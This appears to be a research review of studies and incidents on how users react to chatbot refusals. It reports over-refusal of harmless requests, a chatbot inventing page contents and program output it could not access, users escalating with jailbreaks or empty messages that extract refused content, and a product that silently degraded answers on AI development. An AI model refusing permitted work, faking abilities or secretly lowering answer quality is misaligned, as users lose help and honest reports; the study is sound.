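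Zheng's team found that the best predictor of satisfaction was whether the reply matched the participant's expectations. However, participants rated the match and their satisfaction one after the other, about the same reply, so the two ratings may reflect much the same opinion.

### Partial compliance as users see it

Participants rated the partly compliant replies about as transparent as open refusals that gave a reason (4.4 and 4.3). They therefore did not judge transparency by whether the chatbot had told them that it was withholding something.

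Participants noticed that partial compliance fell short of a full answer. On a scale of how far the chatbot had complied, they rated it 1.34 points below a full answer, compared with 4.18 points below for a direct refusal. The averages don't measure how many participants recognised partial compliance as a way of declining, and some may have thought it was just a mediocre answer.

People may therefore like partial compliance because it hides the refusal or because it gives them some information. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the redirections both made the refusal explicit and offered something other than what the user had asked for. A sixth reply could have done so by giving the same general information as partial compliance and adding a sentence about what it left out. If people rated this reply as highly as partial compliance, the information would explain the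 appeal, whereas a rating as low as that of the redirections would mean that concealment explained it.

The good ratings for partial compliance may not carry over to replies that state openly what they omit. Safe completions can do this, so developers who use safe-completion training would find it useful to know how users rate such replies.

Ordinary preference training may not produce partial compliance by itself. Zheng's team tested six reward models, which score replies during such training, and found that they often ranked partial compliance below the other refusal styles. The nine chat models in the study also used partial compliance less than the other styles.

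### Rare and frequent refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, varied how often people saw a refusal. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with prepared replies, on subjects such as health, law and finance. Half of the answers were deliberately false. One of the five groups of participants saw no refusals. Two groups saw two refusals, one group with reasons and the other without, and the remaining two groups saw four, split the same way.

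These refusals expressed a lack of knowledge, not a safety concern. The replies stated that the system couldn't answer, and any reason given was that it had found too little or conflicting information. Such a refusal doesn't imply that the user did anything wrong, so people may react differently to a refusal based on a safety policy.

The table shows average satisfaction with the refusals, from 1 ("not at all satisfied") to 5.

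| Refusals among the 18 replies | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving reasons helped when refusals were rare. The gain in the lower row was smaller and not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation cannot make up for refusing too often. That is plausible, but people who saw four refusals also read each of the two stock reasons twice, so they may have tired of the repetition more than of the refusals. Varied and specific reasons might have helped for longer.

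Irritation at frequent refusals would also have been hard to detect on the scale, because people who received only two bare refusals already rated them close to the minimum. Doubling the number could hardly lower the rating further.

In every group that saw refusals, participants were much more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones on a five-point scale. Many participants evidently liked having an answer even when they had some doubt about it. Nahar's team warns that if raters reward a doubtful guess over an admission of ignorance, preference training can teach a model to guess.

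Refusals did not make a system's other answers seem more trustworthy either. Participants judged the cautious system's answers no more accurate than those of the system that never refused.

After the last question, participants rated the system as a whole on 13 items, including competence, trustworthiness and their intention to use it again, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the five groups. However, participants with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale than the systems that did. These participants were also worse at telling false answers from true ones, so removing refusals to please them would expose them to more errors that they would miss.

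### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Participants in these experiments rated replies to questions that someone else had written. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors write their own requests, see replies from two models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single request. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to sort all the replies. The classifier was right 88% of the time on a held-out test. In an ethical refusal, the model declines because the request is unsafe, illegal or improper. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks the ability or information to answer.

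| Reply | Share of all replies | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave an ordinary answer, technical refusals won 13% of comparisons, ethical refusals won 4%, and answers with an ethical disclaimer won 27%, so voters tolerated some moralising when they also got an answer. Across all their comparisons, ethical refusals tied 41% of the time and lost about half the time.

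Pasch also found that the penalty was milder when the request was clearly sensitive. He ran the refused requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 30% of them. Ethical refusals won 11% and lost 43% of comparisons on flagged requests, and won 7% and lost 55% on the others. They did best on requests about illegal activity (15% won, 34% lost) and hate (17% won, 44% lost), though only 41 requests were flagged for hate. They won just 5% of comparisons on requests flagged as violent.

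Pasch takes this as a sign that people accept a refusal more readily when they can see the justification. Another possible reason is that the other model often refuses plainly illegal requests too, so voters have no answer to prefer over the refusal. The high share of ties on requests about illegal activity, 51%, fits this explanation, but Pasch's breakdown by topic does not separate comparisons in which both models refused from those in which only one did.

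More detailed refusals also won more often. Among ethical refusals, win rates were 9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of added length, and 1.6 points higher for each standard deviation in how closely the wording followed the request. But when Pasch analysed all replies together, longer ones also won more often, by about 8 points per standard deviation, though length made no significant difference among technical refusals. Voters may have preferred longer text in general, or the longer refusals may have offered more help.

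### Why the votes are not a causal estimate

Both replies in a comparison respond to the same request, so it is fair to infer that voters usually preferred an answer to a refusal. Comparisons between ethical and technical refusals are harder to interpret, because models give the two kinds in response to different requests, and those differences may also affect the votes.

Ethical refusals could lose more often than refusals based on a model's technical limits because the competing answers are better, even if voters disliked both kinds of refusal equally. Suppose a model declines to give today's gold price because it has no live data. If the other model states a price, it has probably made one up or used an old one, and a voter who realises this may well prefer the refusal. But if a model declines to write a crude joke, the other model can just write it. Pasch controls for which models took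 part and how long the replies were, but not for what the other model could offer.

An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning users to see an answer, an ethical refusal or a technical refusal to the same set of requests. The result would still depend on who took part. People who visit a website to compare chatbots, often to see what the chatbots can do, may have less patience with refusals than people who want help with a letter.

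### Refusals in conversations about mental health

In ratings and votes, people judge one reply at one moment. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, asked people about refusals during longer relationships with a chatbot. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals.

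Several users saw the chatbot as a friend or ally, and a refusal felt like a withdrawal of support. One told the chatbot that alcohol affected him more as he aged, and it replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt patronised and began to wonder what the company might do with what he had told the chatbot.

The users distinguished hard refusals, which openly decline, from soft ones, which redirect the conversation within an otherwise friendly reply. One woman recalled feeling shame at her first hard refusal, but she came to prefer hard refusals because she could at least tell what was happening. She called the soft ones "camouflaged" and thought they spoiled the voice she had relied on for support.

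Her account suggests that the good ratings for partial compliance may not hold among regular users. She had met soft refusals often enough to recognise their stock phrases. If other regular users learn to do the same, quiet refusals may lose their advantage over time, and users may also trust the developer less. One interview cannot show how common this is, but Zheng's experiment could not have detected it because each participant saw only one partially compliant reply.

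A man who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later said it had been right. The same advice was of little use to another user, who feared that calling a crisis line could bring the police to her home. A third switched from ChatGPT to Gemini after a refusal.

The professionals mostly supported referring people to human care, because they thought an unpredictable reply in a crisis was the greater risk. They also worried about how people might react to a refusal. One said a depressed person could take it as proof that even the AI did not want to help. Another pointed out that a therapist who has to break a client's trust can work to repair it, which a chatbot may be unable to do.

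In the survey, Tang and colleagues asked both groups to rate the psychological effect of refusals in written scenarios, from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64. With so few people and such widely spread ratings, the difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups expected the long-term effects to be better than the immediate ones, but the researchers did not follow anyone over time to test this.

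The study's definition of refusal also favours negative accounts. It covers any reply that fails to engage with a request in the way the user expects in that context, which makes disappointment almost part of the definition. The team took its scenarios from news stories and Reddit, where people tend to report bad experiences, and acknowledges this bias. The interviews are valuable for showing how a refusal can hurt or help someone, but they cannot show how often either happens.

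### Poor delivery or dislike of being denied

Researchers draw different lessons from low ratings of refusals. Zheng's team argues that developers should concentrate on writing better refusals instead of trying to detect harmful intent. Nahar's team warns that dissatisfaction alone doesn't justify relaxing a refusal policy. They disagree about how much of the dislike comes from the way a chatbot declines and how much from not getting the answer.

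Zheng's ratings allow a rough estimate. A direct refusal and a refusal with a reason both withhold the whole answer, so the difference between them reflects delivery. Compared with a full answer, the direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and the refusal with a reason by 2.68. The share of the loss that a reason recovered was

(3.45 − 2.68) ÷ 3.45 ≈ 22%

On this measure, better delivery helps but leaves most of the loss. Better wording than GPT-4o's might recover more. Tang's interviewees suggested, for example, that the chatbot should ask what the user means before refusing, or blame its own limits instead of the user's request. Nobody has shown that people will rate an open refusal nearly as highly as an answer, and there is little reason to expect them to, since people who ask a question usually want the answer.

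If people mainly dislike being denied, their ratings are not a reason to comply. Someone who asks how to get into a neighbour's email account will be happier with instructions, but the ratings won't include the neighbour's view. Nahar's participants preferred false answers to refusals, but that doesn't mean chatbots should give more false answers. A developer has to weigh the effect of a refusal on the person who asked against the harm it prevents, which ratings don't measure.

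By the same reasoning, low ratings matter when a refusal prevents no harm. All of Zheng's questions appeared harmless, so a chatbot that refused to answer them would be over-refusing. In Pasch's data, the moderation tool did not flag 70% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds. The tool may have missed some harmful requests, but others were light-hearted jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusing such requests dissatisfies users and has little benefit, and a gentler refusal would be a poor substitute for an answer.

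### Saying you would come back

Immediately after each reply, Zheng's participants rated how likely they were to keep using the chatbot, and a direct refusal lowered the average from 5.5 to 2.5. Nahar's participants rated their intention to use the system again only after all 18 replies, as part of an overall rating that hardly differed between groups. A refusal may put people off at first but matter less once they have had several answers. The studies also differ in other ways, so the timing of the question may not fully explain the different results.

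Participants in both experiments were paid to rate replies to questions they had no personal need to ask, and they did not have to act on what they said. Their answers may not match what users do, since an annoyed user with work to finish may stay with the same chatbot and a fairly satisfied one may leave for a cheaper product. Conversation logs are a more direct test of behavior because they record whether people send another message.

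Being willing to use a chatbot again is also different from being willing to raise the refused subject again. A person might use the chatbot every day but never return to that subject, or might immediately rephrase the request. Zheng's questionnaire had no item about repeating the request, and Pasch excluded conversations with more than one request, in which a refused user could have rephrased.

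## What users do after a refusal, as seen in conversation logs

Simply comparing refused conversations with answered ones in the logs would give a misleading picture of how refusals affect what users do. Models refuse some kinds of request much more often than others, and the people who send those requests may behave differently whatever reply they get. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a crude insult may leave after one message even if the chatbot supplies it.

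In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used logs to separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of the request. Refusals made people less likely to continue the conversation for about half of the models with enough data, and had no clear effect for the rest.

### Why near-identical prompts get different replies

Most chat products choose each word partly at random, using probabilities from a language model, so the same prompt may get a refusal in one conversation and an answer in another. In one log, two people sent Vicuna-13b, an open chat model, identical requests for a violent speech by gangsters. It refused one person, who then left, and gave the speech to the other, who sent another message.

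One such pair doesn't show that the reply made a difference, because both people might have behaved that way regardless. But across thousands of similar prompts, many refusals are due to chance, so the difference in what people do next should come from the reply.

A randomised experiment would give clearer evidence, but companies that access a model through an API cannot change its refusal training to run one. Kireyev's method needs only existing logs, so it also works for models that are no longer in use.

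### The conversations and the outcome

Kireyev used two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from April to August 2023 on a demonstration site where visitors chose a model from a list. WildChat contains conversations with OpenAI models on a free site hosted by Hugging Face, and the ones in this study date from April 2023 to July 2025. Kireyev sorted 354,127 English-language conversations into 19 cells, each covering one model in one pool of conversations.

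The analysis covers only conversations whose first message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool. Harmless prompts score almost zero, and models rarely refuse them. GPT-5.4 mini labelled the first reply in each conversation as a refusal or not. When a content filter rejected its input, the classifier WildGuard labelled the reply instead. The two models agreed on 89% of the replies that both labelled.

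The outcome is re-engagement, meaning that the user sends another message, even an empty one, in the same conversation after the model's first reply. Thirteen of the 19 cells had enough refusals and enough overlap between refused and answered prompts for an estimate that Kireyev considered precise.

### Estimating what would have happened after an answer

Matching near-identical prompts leaves out most of the data, so Kireyev's main estimate uses every conversation in a cell. The method describes each prompt, X, by its moderation score and by 1,024 numbers that are similar for prompts with similar content. Two statistical models then make predictions from X:

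- e(X) is the probability that the chat model refuses the prompt.
- m₀(X) is the probability that the user continues if the chat model answers.

Let Y be 1 if the user actually continued and 0 if not. The effect on the refused conversations is

effect = (1 ÷ number refused) × [ Σ over refused (Y − m₀) − Σ over answered w × (Y − m₀) ], where w = e ÷ (1 − e)

The sum over refused conversations compares what people did with what m₀ predicts they would have done after an answer. This would be enough if the predictions were perfect. The sum over answered conversations corrects for errors in m₀, because those conversations show what people actually did after an answer. The weight, w, gives more influence to prompts that the chat model often refuses. It is 1 for a prompt with a 50% chance of refusal and about 0.11 for one with a 10% chance.

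Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust. With enough data, it is correct if either e or m₀ is correct, provided that no hidden factor affects both the refusal and the user's next step.

Kireyev traces the calculation for one prompt, a request for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin to act like a dog. GPT-4-Turbo received the identical prompt ten times and refused nine times. In one refused conversation, the user left. The predicted chance that this user would have continued after an answer was 0.293, so the conversation adds −0.293 to the total. In the one answered conversation, the user also left, despite a 0.371 predicted chance of continuing. With a weight of 0.99, this adds about +0.37. Because both users left, the pair provides no evidence that the refusal drove anyone away. The method estimated the chance of refusal at roughly one half, when the actual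 share was nine in ten, so predictions for individual prompts can be far off.

### How much re-engagement a refusal costs

The table gives the estimated change in re-engagement caused by a refusal, in percentage points. The "Risky" cells come from a sample that Kireyev drew to contain many prompts that the moderation tool had flagged.

| Model | Conversations | Refusals | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
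| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | 884 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | 5,943 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | 600 | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | 2,311 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | 540 | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | 537 | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | 766 | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
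| Koala-13b | LMSYS | 898 | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | 1,952 | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | 978 | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | 2,994 | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, without chat training | LMSYS | 1,226 | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | 2,613 | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Seven cells show a clear loss, of about 3 to 17 points. In the other six, the interval includes zero, but that doesn't always mean refusals had no effect. Kireyev judged precision before adjusting for people who appear many times in a log, and with that adjustment the interval for GPT-3.5-turbo is 28 points wide. The interval for GPT-4.1-mini is very narrow, but other figures in the paper imply that only 1% to 2% of the people it refused would have continued after an answer, so refusals could hardly have lowered that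 share.

With Koala-13b, another open chat model, people continued the conversation 21 percentage points less often after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted gap is only 3 points. The raw gap greatly overstates the effect because refusals were most common for risky prompts, and people who sent those often left after one reply anyway. The size of the correction is uncertain, since matching similar prompts directly gives a gap of 10.6 points.

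GPT-4o appears in two cells, with a loss of 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in risky traffic. Kireyev takes this as evidence that the loss after a refusal depends on the users as well as the model. That is plausible, but chance could also explain the gap. If the two estimates are independent, the difference is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

The paper's figures imply that about 18% of the refused users in general traffic would have continued after an answer, compared with 10% in risky traffic. Refusals therefore removed about 42% of continuations in general traffic and 29% in risky traffic, a smaller contrast than the percentage-point drops suggest. Both groups contain only prompts above the moderation threshold, so even the general-traffic result provides little evidence about refusals of plainly harmless requests.

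### GPT-4-Turbo in numbers

The largest cell contains 36,410 conversations with the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo. The model refused 16.32% of the first requests, and the estimated effect was −13.39 points:

- refusals: 36,410 × 0.1632 ≈ 5,940
- conversations that ended because of the refusal: 5,940 × 0.1339 ≈ 800

The interval around the effect corresponds to roughly 420 to 1,170 conversations that ended because of a refusal. The paper's figures also imply that about 14% of the refused users continued, compared with 27% who would have continued after an answer. Of the 5,940 refused conversations, about 840 continued, 800 ended because of the refusal, and 4,300 would have ended at that point anyway. A developer who counted every conversation that stopped at a refusal as a loss would overstate the number lost to refusals more than sixfold.

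### Could a hidden difference explain the loss?

The estimates depend on the prompt description capturing everything that affects both the refusal and the user's next step. For example, the description might omit a jailbreak phrase that makes the model more likely to refuse and is also more common among users who leave quickly.

Kireyev used a method from the statistician Paul Rosenbaum to test how strong such a factor would have to be. If two matched prompts seem equally likely to get a refusal, a hidden factor could still multiply the odds for one of them by Γ. The test finds the smallest Γ that could make the result statistically insignificant. In six of the 13 cells, this Γ was above 3, so a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to have that effect.

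Six cells pass the test, but only four of them are among the seven with clear losses in the main estimate. The other two, Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini in general traffic, show no clear effect in that estimate. The test applies to simpler matched comparisons, in which their losses were larger.

People who send the same prompt repeatedly are another problem. In the three largest WildChat cells, 77% to 84% of the matched pairs came from a single internet address. If someone is refused, pastes the same prompt into a new conversation, gets an answer and carries on, the refused conversation would count as a loss even though the user never left.

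When Kireyev matched only prompts from different addresses, the loss for the November version of GPT-4-Turbo rose from 11.9 points to 27.6. These matches were looser, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but repeat users probably don't explain the whole effect. The outcome measure is the same whether people left the site or started again in a new conversation.

The choice of judge mattered less for the larger effects. With WildGuard's labels alone, all seven losses remained, but the one for Vicuna-13b was no longer significant. The Llama model without chat training went from no effect to a loss of 2.4 points, which weakens Kireyev's suggestion that the aversion arises only with safety-trained models.

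The method also works worst for the models that refuse most. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the prompts above the threshold, which left too few answers for comparison, so it is not among the 13 cells. The 13 cells also include no Claude models, because the Claude cells had too few refusals in total.

### What people send after a refusal

Users sent another message in 3,046 (14%) of the 22,242 refused conversations in the 13 cells. A judge model sorted these messages by purpose, along with a sample of messages that followed an answer. The table leaves out empty messages.

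| Purpose of the next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retry, rephrase or refine the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Jailbreak or other escalation | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| New topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complaint | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 4.3% | 1.9% |

The top row describes different behaviour in the two columns, because people who get an answer are usually refining a request the model has already met, while people who get a refusal are still trying to get theirs met. Escalation and complaints are easier to compare, and both were far more common after a refusal.

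As a share of all refusals, these reactions were uncommon. For every 1,000 refusals, about 863 conversations ended, 93 continued with a retry or escalation, 18 with an empty message, 12 with a new topic and 10 with a complaint. Roughly one refusal in ten led to another attempt in the same conversation, far below the one in two in the earlier invented example. The true share is higher because these counts leave out people who tried again in a new conversation or returned to the subject later.

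A complaint rate of 1% also means that developers who rely on complaints will hear from very few of the people whose requests are refused. But these logs would not include complaints made on social media or to the company.

### How one policy can lose some users and multiply the attempts of others

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model whose refusals seemed to make people clearly more likely to write again, by an estimated 8.2 points. That estimate is very uncertain because the same people account for many of the conversations. When Kireyev matched only prompts from different addresses, the estimate fell to 1.9 points, with an interval that again included zero.

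Kireyev attributes GPT-3.5-turbo's positive estimate to persistent users, but its empty messages are a better explanation. They made up 41% of the messages after a refusal in this cell and at most 5.5% in any other. Kireyev notes that 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal retried or escalated the request, but the share across all 13 cells was also 78%, so persistence doesn't explain why GPT-3.5-turbo stands out.

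An empty message made the model generate another reply. In conversations Kireyev spot-checked, that reply often contained the content the model had just refused. The typical GPT-3.5-turbo refusal was 62 characters long, and the whole increase came from the shorter refusals. For the November version of GPT-4-Turbo, shorter refusals lost more users than longer ones (16.6 points compared with 9.6), so the effect of a short refusal differed between the two models.

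All of Kireyev's estimates are net figures that combine people who leave because of a refusal with people who stay only to get past it. Suppose 1,000 people each make a request that the model refuses 80% of the time. After a refusal, 90% leave and 10% send the request again until they get an answer. The model refuses 800 people at first, of whom 720 leave and 80 persist. Each new attempt has a 20% chance of an answer, so those 80 people need five more attempts each on average. This brings the totals to 1,400 attempts and 1,120 refusals. The 80 people who persist are 8% of the users and make about a third of the attempts.

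Counting users instead of attempts would show that most of them had gone.

### Refusals about ability in programming conversations

People also get refusals when they ask for something the system cannot do. For *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues searched 11,429 WildChat conversations involving Python for such requests. The WildChat chatbot could not open web pages, run code or draw pictures, but instead of saying so, it sometimes claimed to have read a linked page or presented made-up output as the result of running a program.

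The researchers identified 450 conversations in which the user seemed to expect an ability the chatbot lacked. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" found refusals in 138 of them (30.7%). This is a lower bound because the search misses indirect wording. Most of these refusals were about ability, but in one the model declined to collect data from a website on the grounds that this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies.

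After a refusal, some users pasted in the text of a page that the model could not open. One person spent five turns asking for graphs of stock prices, although the model had explained that it could not create images. Another kept asking for the contents of a log file the model could not access. After several requests, the model made up an example, so the user still did not have the file's contents.

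O'Brien's team also checked whether the same internet address made the same kind of request in more than one conversation.

| Request | Conversations with an open refusal | Addresses that asked again in another conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a picture or produce other non-text output | 62.9% | 0 of 62 |
| Run code | 35.7% | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Calculate something | 25.9% | 7 of 77 (9%) |
| Read a web page | 25.3% | 26 of 144 (18%) |

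The researchers suggest that people stop asking once they can see that a request has failed, but keep asking when the model pretends to comply. The top and bottom rows of the table fit this explanation, but the middle rows fit it less well. Models refused calculations about as rarely as requests to read web pages, yet only half as many people repeated their calculation requests.

People may also need web pages more often than pictures when they write programs. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people who met an obvious refusal may have left the site before they could repeat the request. The coding rules also tended to exclude people who accepted a program in place of a picture, which raised the refusal rate for pictures.

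Even if visible refusals do stop people from asking again, safety refusals may not have the same effect. People have no reason to reword a request once they learn that a chatbot cannot draw, but after a refusal on policy grounds they may suspect that the model could answer if they asked differently.

### Dissatisfied ChatGPT users in the GPT-3.5 period

Researchers can't tell from logs alone why people stopped. In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people to share recent conversations with GPT-3.5, pick out the replies that had disappointed them, and describe what they did next. After quality checks, the data covered 94 users and 377 replies.

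Refusals accounted for 27 complaints, or 5.17% of the total. Users rated their dissatisfaction with refusals at 6.37 out of 10 on average, close to the highest category average, 6.52 for inaccurate information. After a refusal, users often tried nothing further or ended the conversation. Across all categories, 72% of complaints remained unresolved.

Refusals made up 8.6% of complaints from people who said they knew little about language models, compared with 3.9% from those who said they knew a lot. The first group was also more likely to give up without trying anything. The counts are small, at 13 and 11 complaints about refusals. The study also relied on memory, paid participants for each disappointing reply they submitted, and left out conversations held for fun or to test the system. Current models word their refusals very differently from those studied. The study is useful mainly as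 an early sign that many people don't know what to do after a refusal.

### Following requests through a change of model

No log study found for this report follows one category of request before and after a developer changes its model or policy. Weidener and colleagues compared three Claude Opus versions, but they used fixed prompts rather than conversations with users.

The three versions of GPT-4 that Kireyev studied come closest. The table shows how often each version refused the prompts in its cell, and how often it refused those with moderation scores in the top tenth. The last column is the overall refusal rate multiplied by the estimated loss.

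| Version | Refused, all prompts | Refused, riskiest prompts | Loss per refusal | Conversations lost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 4.1% | 11% | 17.4 points | 7 |
| November 2023 | 16.3% | 42% | 13.4 points | 22 |
| January 2024 | 9.3% | 26% | 9.8 points | 9 |

Each refusal seems to have driven away fewer people in the later versions, but the November version refused so much more often that it lost the most conversations overall. The apparent decline in losses per refusal may be chance, since the gap between the oldest and newest versions is only about 1.2 standard errors. The versions also served different people at different times, and the riskiest tenth mixes every kind of content the moderation tool flags. The comparison therefore can't show how a change in refusal training affected demand for any one category.

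Refusals can also become more common without any new training. In WildChat, which recorded the exact version of each model, the November version of GPT-4-Turbo refused 8.4% of prompts in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024. After Kireyev's analysis controlled for the content and risk of the prompts, the date barely improved predictions of refusal. The rise therefore probably came from changes in what people asked, although the monthly refusal rates alone could easily be mistaken for evidence of a stricter policy.

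### Older models and unusual users

Most of the models in these logs date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest, GPT-4.1-mini, is from April 2025. OpenAI adopted safe-completion training for GPT-5 later that year, and no comparable estimate exists of how people react to the replies this training produces. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests newer models on 100,000 English WildChat prompts and reports refusal rates of 2.3% for Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. But the researchers reran old prompts, so the results include no reactions from the people who wrote them.

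The people who used these sites were also unusual. Kireyev describes many as enthusiasts and testers, and warns against assuming that the effects would be the same size in consumer products. Someone who visits a research site to see what a model will do may enjoy trying to get past a refusal, or may be only curious and leave after one reply. A paying customer with work to finish could be more or less patient, so it isn't clear which way the results would change.

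### Users who move elsewhere

A single conversation doesn't show whether a user who stops after a refusal has given up on the subject or taken it elsewhere. On the LMSYS site, people could choose another model from the list, which would begin a new conversation. WildChat users could go to ChatGPT itself. In both cases, the original conversation would end even though the person was still looking for an answer.

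*MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study that combined conversations with users' own accounts of them, describes how people can respond to a poor reply by abandoning the task, switching tools or sending more messages to repair the result. One participant explained the end of a long coding session by saying, "it was too much work to continue troubleshooting". The transcript alone would not have shown whether the person had given up, solved the problem or taken it elsewhere.

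Conversely, a long conversation may look more successful than it was. Another participant in the pilot exchanged 16 follow-up messages with a model and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but reported afterwards that about a tenth of the content was wrong.

Departures also distort later logs from the same service. If people who dislike refusals leave, those who remain will be more tolerant of refusals or more determined to get round them. The average number of attempts per user could then rise after a stricter policy, even if no individual's interest or behaviour changed. To detect this, a developer would have to track accounts from before the change and count those that became inactive. Even then, the developer could not tell whether their owners had lost interest or were asking another company's model.

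## Hidden and announced restrictions in ChatGPT and Claude, 2025 to 2026

Conversation logs leave out what people say about a chatbot elsewhere, and public complaints can change a product within days. Between September 2025 and November 2026, users of ChatGPT and Claude protested several times about restrictions, and much of the argument was about how visible the companies had made them. Few of these restrictions came from refusal training. Most relied on a safety classifier and a second model, and one deliberately made answers worse.

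| Restriction | Mechanism | What users saw |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: sensitive messages, from September 2025 | Automatic routing to another model (model fallback) | A label with the other model's name |
| Claude Fable 5: cybersecurity and biology, from June 2026 | Safety classifier, then fallback | A notice with the other model's name |
| Claude Fable 5: frontier AI development, at launch | Detection, then deliberate degrading | An ordinary-looking reply |
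| Claude Fable 5: frontier AI development, after the reversal | Safety classifier, then fallback | A notice with the other model's name |
| Claude Fable 5.2: some AI research skills, November 2026 | Training that limited the skill | An ordinary-looking reply |

### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive ChatGPT messages to a different model from the one the user had selected. It wanted conversations with signs of acute distress to go to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, because it had found that these models followed its safety guidelines more consistently. Many users preferred an older model, GPT-4o, for its warmth. The Decoder, a news site about AI, mentions reports that GPT-4o may have assisted in suicides.

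The router changed which model replied without changing how the selected model had learned to refuse. Someone who chose GPT-4o and complained about a bad day at work might get a reply marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". A refusal detector would probably count that reply as an answer, but some users didn't, and one accused OpenAI of "outright denying service to paying customers".

The complaints peaked in November 2025, when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its new model, GPT-5.1. Within hours the post had more than 1,200 comments and 1,300 downvotes. Users said the router reacted to emotional remarks that showed no suicidal intent and to fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons games. They asked why ChatGPT offered a choice of models if the router could override it, and wanted paying customers to be able to switch the router off. OpenAI's staff answered few questions, though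 the company said Reddit had hidden some of their answers because of heavy downvoting. OpenAI promised to work on the feedback.

The label let users see which of their messages had triggered the switch, but it gave them no way to refuse the switch. Hiding it might not have prevented the complaints, since people who liked GPT-4o found the newer models cold and would probably have noticed the change of tone. Besides complaints about routing, the thread's comment count includes objections to content filters, lost conversation context and the decline of older models. As The Decoder points out, the forum attracts unusually engaged users, while most ChatGPT users never explore the choice of models.

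### Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. When its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, the product openly passed the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. For requests about frontier AI development, Fable 5 would still reply, but the system would lower the quality of the reply without telling the user.

Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, quotes the original system card, which listed three possible methods for weakening the model's answers rather than making it refuse. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for example by adding an instruction. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, which a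 developer can use only for flagged requests.

The restriction covered work such as building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) that it worries about speeding up other developers who may lack adequate safeguards. Many critics suspected a commercial motive, and Anthropic could easily have had both motives.

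Anthropic estimated that the hidden measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage that Willison (2026) reproduced. The traffic figure makes the restriction look negligible, but the affected organisations could have met it often. If 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the affected traffic and used the model as much as the average customer, the affected share of their requests would be

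0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30%

If they used it ten times as much as the average customer, the share would be 3%.

### A backlash without visible refusals

Critics learned of the policy from a paragraph on page 13 of the 319-page system card. The backlash began within hours of the launch, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Few people could have received a degraded answer by then, and those who had could not have been sure of it. The disclosure was therefore enough to make the restricted category a public controversy within a day, even though users had noticed almost no refusals.

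Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" misaligned. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy supported the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a research group, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

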